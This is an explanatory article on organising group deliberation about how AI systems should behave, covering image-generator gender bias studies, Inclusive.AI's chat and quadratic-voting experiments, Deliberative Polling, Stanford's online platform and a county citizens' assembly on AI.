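# Group dialogue about AI values, and how to get participants to speak

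## What is a group dialogue about AI values, and why hold one?

A group dialogue about AI values is an organised conversation in which members of a community tell one another how they think an AI system should behave, and why. The community is the set of people whose views the organisers want the dialogue to represent. They may share an identity, a place, an institution or just a product they use. Some groups talk aloud, in a room or on a video call. Others work in writing, and their participants may never meet. They read statements by strangers, vote on them and add their own. "Collective dialogue" is the general term for structured exchanges of both kinds, though on the platform Remesh it also means a specific written format. Giving and weighing reasons about how an AI system ought to behave is called AI value deliberation.

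A group might discuss whom an image generator should show when a user asks only for "a CEO" or "a nurse". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, listed this question in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), its announcement of a grant programme. The company wanted to know how a model should balance varied pictures against uniform ones.

People can disagree about how an image generator should depict CEOs and nurses without any of them having the facts wrong. One person wants the pictures to match the workforce. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses US figures in which women are 31% of chief executives and 87% of registered nurses, so on this view most of the CEOs would still be men and most of the nurses women. Another person wants an even split, because pictures affect what children think they can become. A third wants the generator to produce whatever the user probably had in mind.

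Image generators have not reliably followed any of these policies. Gupta and Brown made 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, and 76% of the pictures showed men. Women make up 48% of US scientists but made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures. A policy of matching the workforce also requires someone to choose which workforce. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators with German employment statistics and did not find the exaggeration that earlier work had found against US figures, though its matching of job categories was rough.

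Telling the generator to be diverse doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tried this with five generators in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*. The share of women among the CEOs pictured rose from 0% to 100% for Grok-2 Image but fell from 56% to 33% for FLUX.1-dev. With ten pictures per condition, those percentages are very approximate, but a swing from none to all is unlikely to be chance. A developer can't avoid the problem by staying neutral, either. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) asked a Google generator and an OpenAI generator for "a person" and three similar phrases. Google's produced more women and OpenAI's more men, and more than 96% of the people from each looked white.

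### How developers turn a judgement into behaviour

At present, someone inside a company usually makes these choices. Developers mainly rely on written rules and human ratings. To collect ratings, they ask people to compare several answers to the same request, then train the model to be more likely to produce the kind people preferred.

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec has a small set of hard rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults, which are the model's best guess at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. A request for "a CEO" with no further detail calls for such a default. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a comparable document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content directly shapes how Claude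 behaves. Fortune (2026) reported that during training the model uses the written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, so the company does not depend on human feedback alone.

Some image generators rewrite the user's short request into a longer one before drawing anything, which is another point where a judgement can enter. OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card* (2023) describes tests of whether this rewriting correctly added gender and race to the prompts that should have them. Somebody had to decide which prompts those were. The more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers automatic checks of both the request and the finished picture against company policy, with results for sexual, hateful, violent and several other kinds of image, but gives no figures on the gender or race of the people depicted.

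Public input could change the wording of a default, the choice of raters and their instructions, the conditions for rewriting a prompt, or what a company measures. Researchers have already used it to train a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how they gathered the public's preferences on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, turned those preferences into a constitution, and trained the model to follow it.

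OpenAI argues that all this would still be necessary even with a sufficiently intelligent model. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is a definite standard of success, but it does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. That seems right for the CEO question, at least, because even complete labour statistics would leave open whether pictures ought to match them.

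### Surveys, interviews, focus groups and deliberation

A researcher who wants to know what people think about the CEO question could run a survey, which is easier than getting them to talk to each other. A survey puts the same questions to many people separately and shows how their answers divide. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between five and twenty prompts on contentious subjects and explained their choices. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes to the Spec where they disagreed. But the participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and OpenAI says a better method would need more time for deliberation, among other things.

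Surveys also leave it unclear what an answer means. Klassert and colleagues built a website where visitors saw pictures of the same occupation from two image generators and voted on which generator was less biased. The votes only partly matched the standard statistical measures of bias. The voters may have disagreed with the measures, or they may have taken "bias" to mean something else, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

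An interviewer can ask people about their answers. For *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people for an hour each. Participants first described or sketched what they expected from a prompt such as "a manager", then looked at the pictures that AI generators had produced. Finally, they chose between those pictures and a set made from prompts reworded to reduce stereotypes. Many wanted diversity but still leaned towards the familiar stereotype. One said that conventional pictures of "a beautiful person" fitted expectations, then saw a more varied set and decided it was better. A survey with a single question would have recorded only the first opinion. But the pictures prompted these second thoughts, and participants in an interview don't have to answer one another.

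In a focus group, a moderator brings a handful of people together to talk, and the researcher listens for the words they use, what they take for granted, and which remarks prompt others. For example, a group of nurses might hardly care about the gender of AI-generated nurses, but be annoyed that every one has a stethoscope and is shown doing nothing. A questionnaire would have missed this because nobody would have thought to ask about it. However, the conversation is meant to give the researcher material, and the group isn't required to work through its disagreements.

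Deliberation gives the group that duty. Participants usually get some information, hear reasons on several sides and try to work out what they think. A facilitator, who may be a person or a program, runs the discussion without taking part as a member. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends deliberating on how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice from the think tank New America for an event about the assembly. The assembly was a mini-public, which is a small group, usually picked by lot, that deliberates on behalf of a larger population. On the CEO question, a process like this could show which opinions people keep after hearing an objection from someone who disagrees, and what they will accept even though they would have preferred something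 else. It takes far more of each person's time than a survey does, and the Snohomish members spent over 1,000 hours between them.

### Deliberation, debate, negotiation and voting

*Online Deliberation Design* (Davies and Chandler, 2011), a review of research on online forums, defines group deliberation as "formal discussion and debate" and focuses on communication that is reasoned, purposeful and interactive. OpenAI's 2023 definition places more emphasis on how deliberation affects participants, who come to understand each other's views and reconsider their own.

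The important part of deliberation is that participants reconsider their views. A debater defends a side and loses by conceding a point, but someone deliberating can concede a point without losing anything. Negotiators trade and don't have to persuade each other. For example, one might accept a fifty-fifty split of CEOs if the other leaves the nurses alone. Voting adds up preferences, and voters don't have to give reasons.

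Actual meetings mix these. Davies and Chandler point out that a deliberation may aim to reach a decision, change what people believe or know, or simply produce ideas, and that groups with a decision to make spend more of their effort arguing over competing options. A vote often comes at the end. In OpenAI's description of a democratic process, people exchange opinions, deliberate, and then decide by a transparent method, such as majority voting.

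### Why talk in a group at all?

One argument for group dialogue is that people form better-grounded views after hearing others. Someone who thinks of the CEO question purely as a matter of accuracy may never have considered how the pictures affect the people who see them. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which inclusive AI-generated faces reduced viewers' racial and gender biases and non-inclusive ones increased them, whether or not the faces were labeled as AI-generated. A briefing sheet could convey that result, but other participants can add experience, such as what it is like to be a male nurse whom every patient takes for the doctor. When participants tell one another their views, reasons and experiences, this is called perspective-sharing.

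The argument holds only if participants change their views because of the reasons and experiences they hear, not because they want to fit in or because the most confident person talked longest. It also requires a group whose members know different things, since people who agree for the same reasons have little to teach one another.

The other argument is that AI systems affect people who had no hand in designing them, and those people may have a claim to help decide how the systems behave. This would hold even if nobody learned anything from the dialogue. The people affected include some who never use the systems, since anyone can come across a generated face in an advertisement. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 announcement that no single individual, company or country should dictate how AI systems behave.

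A moral argument for group dialogue starts from the premise that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. This applies only when the effects are serious or hard to avoid (a restaurant's neighbours don't get to vote on its menu, for example), and when the dialogue has some chance of influencing the outcome. OpenAI named "participation washing", the use of public involvement for show, among the things that can undermine a democratic process.

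People's claim to take part does not by itself justify a dialogue either, since a ballot might satisfy it. The case for dialogue also requires that people deserve a hearing and a reply as well as a vote. The two arguments can also recommend inviting different people. An organiser who wants better views should look for people with usefully different knowledge, who may not be the people the system affects most.

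### From workplace computers to OpenAI's grants

Both arguments are older than current AI systems. In Scandinavia in the 1970s, researchers and trade unions brought workers into the design of computer systems that were about to change their jobs, and participatory design grew out of that work. Mini-publics developed separately, in politics. From the late 1980s the American political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them briefing materials, small-group discussion and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again. Citizens' assemblies meet for longer and normally write recommendations. British Columbia held a well-known one on its voting system in 2004, and Ireland's took up abortion in 2016. By 2011 there was enough research on online versions for Davies and Chandler to sort the evidence by design choice, such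 as whether participants spoke or typed and whether they used real names or were anonymous. They concluded that success depends on how well the medium suits the task.

In May 2023, OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October that year. OpenAI asked for questions that could not be answered with a yes or no. It said that it cared more about better methods than about the answers, and it did not intend the results to be binding.

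OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and ten winners that took quite different approaches. Deliberation at Scale put small groups on video calls with an AI facilitator. Generative Social Choice reduced a large number of free-text opinions to a short list, with mathematical guarantees of fair representation. The team behind the Philippine news site Rappler ran focus groups online and in person, so the programme did not strictly separate focus groups from deliberations. Several teams looked for proposals with support across opposing camps. A measure that ranks statements by this kind of support, rather than by total support, is called a bridging score. Collective Dialogues reported that every guideline from its US participants had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. Inclusive.AI, which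 set out to involve underserved communities, ran pilot groups that had trouble starting a discussion at all.

OpenAI drew mixed lessons. Some teams recruited participants online who leaned optimistic about AI, which may have skewed the results. Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. The 2025 ranking exercise is part of the same work, although its participants gave their rankings separately.

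Ambitions for public deliberation have grown outside the companies. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), proposing that a citizens' assembly should influence how fast the most advanced systems develop.

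### Will people speak, and does speaking change anything?

Organisers of a group dialogue on any topic need to consider whether people will speak. Sometimes nobody opens the discussion (a failure to start). Sometimes the discussion runs but some members say little or nothing (unequal participation), which can be hard to notice when others say a lot. Organisers can supply a seed topic, a subject or question for the group to start from. In written formats, they can enter seed statements, ready-made opinions for the first arrivals to vote on. They can also send a speaking nudge, a message inviting a silent person or group to say something.

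The usual measure of whether speaking changes anything is opinion shift, the difference between a participant's answers before and after the deliberation. But if opinions about AI drift from day to day, as many of the grant teams found, some shift would appear even among people who had talked to nobody in between.

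## How did Inclusive.AI run its discussions, and what happened when groups fell silent?

Inclusive.AI is a web application where people discuss an example of AI output, first privately with a chatbot and then with one another, before voting on how to change the model that produced it. Four papers describe the project, but they cover only two experiments.

One experiment was about stereotypes in a generated image. *Inclusive.AI*, a report to OpenAI by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, lists 183 participants, of whom 102 were from countries of the Global South, such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and 81 were blind. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, a 2026 article in Scientific Reports by Sharma, Potter and colleagues, describes the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The average votes of the 102 people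 from the Global South match to the fourth decimal place in both. But the article lists 177 participants, with 75 blind people instead of 81, and doesn't explain the difference. The percentages for age and gender are the same in both papers, though they should have changed slightly when six people left the sample. The project's web page, the University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives a third figure of 235 participants.

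In the other experiment, 114 people in the United States discussed ChatGPT's summary of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. *From Experts to the Public* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. *Aligning AI with Public Values*, which the same team presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, covers the same study.

### From a picture to a vote

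In the image study, participants first saw a picture that DALL·E, an OpenAI image generator, had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". The application asked whether they would want the picture presented differently, and they could answer yes, no or maybe. A chatbot then asked follow-up questions about their answer.

This private chat was meant to turn a vague reaction into a stated preference. For example, someone who picks "maybe" may turn out to mind that the CEO is a man but not that the nurse is a woman. An open conversation can also reveal concerns the researchers hadn't considered. One participant from the Global South disliked how close the nurse stood to the CEO, and thought the closeness might look normal if the CEO were a patient.

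Participants then moved to a group discussion, where they could read other people's opinions and compare them with their own. Finally, they voted on four options that the researchers had drawn from what participants said in chats and discussions: keep the current model, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add flags or tags to requests.

Most of these options are about how the model could find out what each user wants. A participant who thought pictures should match the workforce, or who wanted an even split, had no option to vote for. So the discussion included a disagreement about values that the vote couldn't settle.

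The video study followed the same steps. Ten journalists and media scholars first helped the researchers decide what kind of clip to use, and gave their interpretations of a debate video. The researchers then had ChatGPT describe the chosen clip from its frames, sound and captions. Participants read the description, said whether they found it useful, and discussed it with a GPT-4 chatbot. The chatbot received each participant's earlier messages along with the new one, so it could follow up on them. The group discussion was a live chat among participants.

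The tasks took about an hour, but participants had 24 hours after signing in to finish them. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many people were in the group chat at the same time. This matters because a live chat with only one person in it will be silent however well it's designed.

### A chat that was hard to start

Before the main video study, the researchers tried the application on 20 people. These pilot participants also worked with a clip from the 2020 debate and had both a private and a group discussion. The group chat had no suggested topics, and participants struggled to start a discussion. They recommended adding topics, and the researchers did so for the main experiment.

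The topics were ways to improve an AI's account of a video by making it clearer, more comprehensive, more objective or more in-depth. The application encouraged participants to look at the list if they couldn't introduce a topic themselves.

The pilot participants presumably had something to say, since they had just discussed the subject with the application's chatbot, but they seem to have lacked a way to start a conversation with strangers. This is partly a guess, because the published account of the difficulty is two sentences long. Sharma and colleagues don't say how many groups had trouble, how long the silences lasted, or whether anyone eventually spoke. If the pilot participants could also choose when to take part, some may have opened the chat and found nobody there.

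The earlier image study had already displayed a suggested topic. The researchers had designed it after a pilot with 56 people from the United States and the Global South. They don't explain why the video pilot began without a suggested topic.

The researchers added topics after feedback, but they report no comparison of groups with topics and groups without them. The main video study did produce real arguments, so the groups evidently got going. But it also had nearly six times as many people as the pilot, and a larger crowd is more likely to include somebody willing to go first. To measure the topics' effect, the researchers would have had to give them to some groups at random, leave the others with an empty chat, and record how long each group took to produce its first message. They would also have had to count how many members wrote anything, because a list of topics might get one confident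 person typing while everyone else stays as quiet as before.

The suggested topics may also have affected what people talked about. They were all ways to improve the summary, with no reasons to leave it alone. In the main study, participants talked a lot about objectivity and level of detail, which are close to the suggested topics, and "keep the current model" came last in the vote. But the researchers based the topics on the pilot, so the overlap may only mean that both sets of participants cared about the same things. Participants also talked at length about the speakers' emotions, which weren't on the list.

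The pilot also improved the ballot. The original options came from the research literature and included "Context-Aware Adaptation" and "Advanced Modality Integration Technique". Most members of the public probably wouldn't have known what these meant. After the pilot, the researchers replaced them with "provide more specific facts" and "provide analysis of the speaker's emotion and sentiment". They kept the options to leave the model as it was and to build in user feedback. The new wording seems like a clear gain even without a controlled comparison, because people can't express a preference between options they don't understand.

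In their Scientific Reports article, Sharma and colleagues list the static instructions and predefined topics among the limitations of the image study. They suggest that a neutral AI facilitator could help participants understand each other's viewpoints.

### Talking to a chatbot and talking to people

In both experiments, people expressed themselves differently to the chatbot than to each other. Participants in the video study wrote longer sentences in the group and shorter messages to the chatbot. They tended to open the private chat with praise, for example that the summary saved them from watching the whole video again, and to give recommendations and concerns later. In the group, people raised objections and contradicted one another from the start. When one person wrote that fact-checking was desirable, another replied that they wouldn't look for it in a video analysis. Others insisted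 it was crucial, or worried that "even fact-checkers can be biased".

However, participants raised much the same values in both settings. They wanted the summary to convey the speakers' emotions, composure and professionalism, and to make clear who supported or opposed what. They also asked for more facts and a side-by-side comparison of the candidates. In the private chats, participants suggested some more specific design ideas, such as highlighting fake news in red and real news in green.

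Sharma and colleagues slightly oversimplify when they conclude that the journalists emphasised emotion and narrative while the public put factual clarity and emotional neutrality first. Some participants liked how the summary got past the arguing, but others complained that it never mentioned when a candidate was rude, angry or interrupting. An analysis of the speakers' emotions also came second in the vote.

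In the image study, the researchers found that people gave the chatbot scattered, isolated opinions, while the opinions they shared with other people were more carefully considered and often conflicted. In their example from the group discussion, a participant wants to avoid stereotypes so that no group feels marginalised, proposes some kind of standard for what to mention, and then admits to having "no definitive answer". Sharma and colleagues think sycophancy may explain some of the difference. Language models tend to agree with their users, so a chatbot gives people less to argue with.

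That is plausible, but there are more ordinary explanations. Everyone talked to the chatbot first, so they had already had some practice putting their views into words when they joined the group. People also tend to give short answers to a chatbot that keeps asking questions. And a private chat contains only one participant's opinions, so we should expect fewer contradictions in it, however much the chatbot disagrees.

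The evidence also rests mostly on the researchers' impressions. In the video study, two researchers read a fifth of the conversations, agreed on a set of codes, and divided the rest. This is a normal way to find themes, but the papers don't give message lengths or counts of disagreements. The Scientific Reports article on the image study includes a map that places messages with similar meanings near each other, and the researchers cite its spread as a sign that the private chats were scattered. The map covers only messages to the chatbot, so it can't show that messages to other people were less scattered.

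### Tokens and square roots

The vote was the experimental part of both studies. Inclusive.AI's voting methods come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that make collective decisions using software on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member controls. DAO members usually hold tokens, and those with more tokens have more voting power.

The researchers varied the voting method and the distribution of tokens. Under weighted voting, which the papers also call ranked voting, people divide their tokens among the options as they like, and each token counts as one vote. Under quadratic voting, a person's votes for an option equal the square root of the tokens they put on it, so four tokens give two votes and nine give three. Either everyone had the same number of tokens, or 20% of the people, in the role of "early adopters", held 80% of them. The application randomly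 assigned each participant to one of the four combinations (a 2×2 design).

Suppose 30 people share 3,000 tokens. With an equal distribution, each person has 100. With a 20/80 split, six people share 2,400 tokens and the other 24 share 600. If everyone spends all their tokens on a single option, their votes are as follows.

| | Tokens each | Votes each, weighted | Votes each, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
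| 6 early adopters | 400 | 400 | 20 |
| 24 others | 25 | 25 | 5 |

Under weighted voting, each early adopter has 16 times as many votes as each of the other participants, so the six early adopters have 80% of the votes and can outvote the other 24 people. Quadratic voting cuts that advantage to 4 times as many votes. The two groups then have 120 votes each, so the early adopters can no longer outvote everyone else.

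The researchers also recommend quadratic voting because it gives a minority more influence on an issue it cares about strongly. This is true compared with a ballot where everyone gets one vote, but not compared with the weighted ballot they used. For example, two people might have 100 tokens each, with one putting them all on a favourite option and the other spreading them evenly over all four. Under weighted voting, the first person gives that option 100 votes and the second gives it 25. Under quadratic voting, they give it 10 and 5. So quadratic voting protects people who have few tokens, but it gives less weight to strong feelings than weighted voting does.

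None of this affected the results of the video study much. In all four conditions, "Provide more specific facts" got the largest average share of people's tokens (between 33% and 43%), followed by the emotion analysis, the feedback loop, and keeping the current model, in that order. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless write in the conference paper that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with those averages if "outcomes" means which option people favoured.

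The voting method had more of an effect in the image study, at least among participants from the Global South. Those with quadratic ballots gave about 11 percentage points less of their tokens to "use additional user information". The overall difference between the two methods was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but not once the researchers allowed the method's effect to depend on the token distribution (p ≈ 0.11). Still, tracking and applying user preferences was the most popular option on average in all four conditions. Among the blind participants, the voting method made no significant difference. The researchers call the effect of token distribution significant in this group, but its p-value of 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

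These averages count every participant equally, so they don't show which option would win under weighted voting, where some people have more tokens than others. Each condition for blind participants had only 18 to 20 people, so with a 20/80 split, about four people held most of the tokens, and the winner would depend mainly on their preferences.

After voting, participants rated how democratic the process was on scales adapted from V-Dem, a project that measures democracy in different countries. The ratings were generally high, although some people doubted that developers would act on the result. Sharma and colleagues favour combining quadratic voting with equal tokens, though the case for equal tokens is stronger than the case for quadratic voting. In the image study, participants with equal tokens were much less worried about unexpected outcomes, and in the video study, those with equal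 tokens gave higher ratings for political equality.

The ratings of quadratic voting are less consistent. Quadratic voting raised the rating for liberal democracy by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the video study, but lowered it by about a fifth of a point in the image study (p ≈ 0.06). Participants in the image study found quadratic voting fairer but rated it lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. With around ten scales and two factors to test, a few results with p-values near 0.04 would turn up by chance.

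Some of the questions are also a strange way to rate a vote. One item on the video study's political equality scale was "Wealthy individuals do not have more political influence than ordinary citizens". Somebody could reasonably disagree with this and still think the vote they had just taken part in was fair.

### Did the discussion change anyone's views?

Randomising the vote doesn't let us measure the effect of the discussion, because all the participants went through the discussion stage and there was no group to compare them with. The differences between the four voting conditions could have looked the same whether the discussion changed everybody's mind or nobody's.

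In the image study, the discussion makes the voting results harder to interpret. Each voting condition had its own subforum, so people with different ballots also read different conversations. A persuasive person in one of the quadratic subforums may have argued against giving the model more information about users and swayed the others' votes, which would look like an effect of quadratic voting. The video study avoided this problem by assigning people to a voting condition after both discussions.

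Neither experiment reports a measurement of participants' views before and after the group discussion. The video study's survey asked about the voting, the democratic quality of the process, and attitudes to AI, and people voted only once, at the end. In the image study, the researchers collected people's stated preferences during the private chat, which might have allowed some comparison with what they wanted later, but neither the grant report nor the journal article makes that comparison. Participants rated the process 6.23 out of 7 on average for being enjoyable or meaningful, but this rating doesn't show whether the discussion changed their opinions.

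The closest thing to evidence is what participants in the image study said in exit interviews. They stressed that the discussion helped them understand other people's views, and Sharma and colleagues write that it also helped them find feasible compromises. One disabled participant wrote that sharing preferences and experiences had "helped me refine my preferences". But many said they had still voted according to their own preferences. They may have meant that the discussion made no difference, or that it changed their preferences and they voted for the new ones. The researchers believe that participants update their values over time, but they didn't follow anyone over time or report how many people gave each answer.

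## How do spoken deliberations about AI work?

Spoken deliberations usually give participants more help than Inclusive.AI's pilot groups got, which faced an empty chat. Organisers give participants in spoken deliberations something to read or look at, a timetable, a small group to talk in, and a person or program to run the discussion.

### The steps of a Deliberative Poll

Deliberative Polling has the most fixed procedure of the spoken formats. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 uses in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The in-person version goes like this:

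1. Organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey it on the issue.
2. They invite people from the sample to spend a weekend together, and send them a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal.
3. At the event, they assign participants at random to small groups, each with a trained moderator.
4. Each group discusses the proposals and writes questions for the experts.
5. Experts and politicians who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone. The event alternates between these sessions and the small groups.
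6. Participants answer the original survey again.

Because the first survey comes before the event, organisers can check whether attendees differ from those who stay at home. Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, describe a poll with an extra questionnaire on arrival, which helps to separate changes of mind while reading the briefing at home from changes during the weekend.

Participants don't have to agree on anything. Under Stanford's guidelines, moderators should not give opinions, take a show of hands or push for consensus, since any of these could pressure people in the minority. Moderators also don't correct false statements. This keeps them neutral, but a false claim can go uncorrected if nobody else in the group knows better and no expert addresses it.

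Stanford University describes the changes between the surveys as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become more informed and engaged. This is a strong claim, because the poll directly measures only what a few hundred people think after one particular briefing and panel of experts. Its validity depends on how representative the sample is and how balanced the materials are.

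### An hour on the Stanford platform

An in-person poll typically brings together 200 to 300 people, and the organisers pay for travel, accommodation, meals and moderators. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is a cheaper alternative, a website where small groups talk by video and software moderates. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it works.

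Participants log in and wait for others to arrive. The software then puts them into rooms of 8 to 15 people, mostly at random. Organisers used to assign the rooms in advance, but they couldn't predict who would show up, so some rooms ended up much emptier than others. Once the room opens, participants may see a welcome video. They learn how the controls work and introduce themselves, which also lets them try the speaking button before the discussion begins.

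The discussion follows an agenda, usually of three to six items. For example, one item might be the proposal that image generators should show equal numbers of men and women when a user asks for a CEO. A recorded voice introduces the proposal, and the screen lists arguments for and against it that the organisers have checked beforehand. One person speaks at a time, for up to 45 seconds by default, while others wait in a visible queue.

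Anyone who thinks the group has covered an item can press "Move On", which starts a private vote. The group moves on if at least two people agree and they make up more than half of those who respond. So if only three people in a room of twelve respond, two of them can end the item for everybody. Organisers who run experiments can require a larger majority early in an item. If the group never votes to move on, the software ends the item at 120% of its planned time, or at 100% if it's the last one.

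Participants spend the final 15 minutes choosing questions for the experts. Each participant can submit one question, and everyone ranks the list. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. Starting with the top question, the group suggests improvements and the question's author edits the wording. Participants then rank the questions twice more, choosing one winner each time, so that they can avoid picking two that are nearly the same.

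Forty rooms would produce 80 questions this way, far more than a panel could answer. Since April 2025, organisers have been able to use AI to cluster similar questions and write one question for each cluster. The panel can start within minutes of the rooms closing, before people leave.

Each person gets little time to talk. The questions take 15 minutes and the recorded instructions about five, so an hour-long session leaves at most 40 minutes for discussion. With ten participants, that's four minutes each for the whole agenda. Most organisers therefore hold several sessions.

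More than 30,000 people took part in deliberations on the platform between its start in 2018 and December 2025. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants. The largest, on bullying in the metaverse, had 7,863 people from 32 countries, about a quarter of everyone who has used the platform. Eleven of the 54, all since October 2023, have AI in their stated topic. Their subjects include AI in high schools, AI regulation in Taiwan, AI for teenagers, AI and health, and the use of AI in Brazil's public legal aid. The largest of the eleven was a forum for Meta on generative AI, with 1,602 people in four countries. Two others, with 911 participants in October 2024 and 535 in November 2025, were about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

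These figures count everyone the software put in a room at least once, including people who left early or missed later sessions. The generative AI forum scheduled 3.8 hours of discussion for each participant, but its 1,602 participants spent an average of only about two hours in the rooms (3,243 hours in total).

### Conversations and assemblies in person

A village group or a library can't easily recruit a random sample or assemble a panel of experts. Connected by Data, a British organisation that runs the Citizens' Track campaign, wants to give such groups a format they can organise themselves. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, by the organisation's Tim Davies, distinguishes formats by length. A community conversation lasts one and a half to three hours and is open to anyone. A community assembly takes one or two days, and the organisers invite 15 to 50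 people, aiming for a diverse group. A citizens' assembly takes four to six days, with 30 to 100 people chosen by lot, and ends in a report with recommendations.

Davies tried out a conversation in September 2026 with 31 members of the Women's Institute in the English village of Randwick. He had an hour, less than his own minimum. The women sat at six tables, each with a handful of pictures about AI, on subjects such as medical discovery and mining for minerals. They picked pictures that matched how they felt, and some explained their choices to the room. Davies next gave a short history of AI, with a live demonstration, and described five possible futures. Then each table discussed one theme, such as work or education, for ten minutes.

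Davies reports that the women at the tables "got straight into discussion". By then they had spent 15 minutes on the pictures, and many of them presumably knew each other already. People who opened Inclusive.AI's chat were strangers and hadn't started with pictures, so we can't tell whether the pictures, the familiarity or something else made the women quicker to talk.

The balance of the materials was harder to get right. Davies didn't want to leave people afraid, so he presented the fear about each future before the hope, and one woman told him afterwards that this was too positive. He had also asked the tables to imagine gradual progress rather than utopia or disaster. Some participants felt this pushed them towards using AI when they might have preferred to reject it. A Deliberative Poll has the same problem, but its organisers can have people with opposing views check the briefing in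 advance, whereas in a village hall the balance depends on how one facilitator phrases things on the day.

Davies had planned for the group to share messages to decision-makers and vote on them, but time ran out. Instead, he asked people to write a message on a card, and got 15 cards. The cards contain questions, policy requests and ideas, but nobody discussed them, so they show only individual opinions.

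One- or two-day community assemblies are still mostly a plan. CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice for a workshop in Washington, DC, announced that the campaign would write a toolkit in October 2026 so that communities could run these assemblies independently.

### Three weekends in Snohomish County

The Snohomish County assembly used the longest format, with about 40 hours of work in May and June 2026. Its question, how a county should use AI, differs somewhat from how a model should behave, but the two overlap when, for example, an AI system answers residents' calls.

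The organiser, Civic Genius, mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It then selected 40 of those who replied, matching the county's population by age, gender, race and location. New America says that 40 people deliberated, but Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 turned up on the first day and 29 helped make the final recommendations. The selection was random only among people willing to give up three weekends. Civic Genius provided childcare and paid each member $500, or about $12.50 an hour.

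*Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by the local radio station KNKX, gives the fullest account of what happened. On the first weekend, members questioned specialists in technology, law and government. They then went through a list of AI tools the county already had in small groups, including one that suggests questions for 911 operators to ask callers. Some members were annoyed to find so many tools in use before anyone had asked for their views.

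On the second weekend, members acted out scenes, including one in which a caller tried to report a heart attack to an automated phone system that didn't recognize the call as urgent. Members also wrote down what they wanted to raise and discussed it with one other person before joining a table of eight. The director of Civic Genius said this was because not everybody is ready to speak in a big group. Members posted their proposals on the walls and commented on each other's with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought 5% was more appropriate.

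On the last weekend, members edited the proposals and voted anonymously by phone. Thirty-five proposals got the 80% support needed to pass. The final report also listed several dozen proposals with between 50% and 80% support as having "broad support". Members wanted the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer residents' emails, to have humans make all final decisions, and to set up an oversight board.

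A high threshold makes the recommendations hard to dismiss as the work of a faction, but it also favours proposals that few people could object to. For example, one proposal with over 95% support was that the county should consider the budget implications. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job, failed with 79%. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes and needed one more to pass. It was also one of the most contested proposals, and a Deliberative Poll would have reported the split without passing or rejecting the proposal.

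The members had more freedom than participants on the Stanford platform. "They start with a blank page", the director of Civic Genius said in HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). But the organisers still chose the topic. One member complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The director replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls. A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators added them to the report as an appendix.

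Members also asked why no county employees had come to speak. The county executive had kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. This seems like a mistake, because staff could have explained how they use the tools without having any say over the recommendations. A Deliberative Poll does this by having people with opposing interests answer questions in the open.

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that FIDE North America would both advise on the assembly's design and evaluate the process, so any evaluation of the design would partly review FIDE's own advice. The county council formally recognised the assembly's recommendations in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*).

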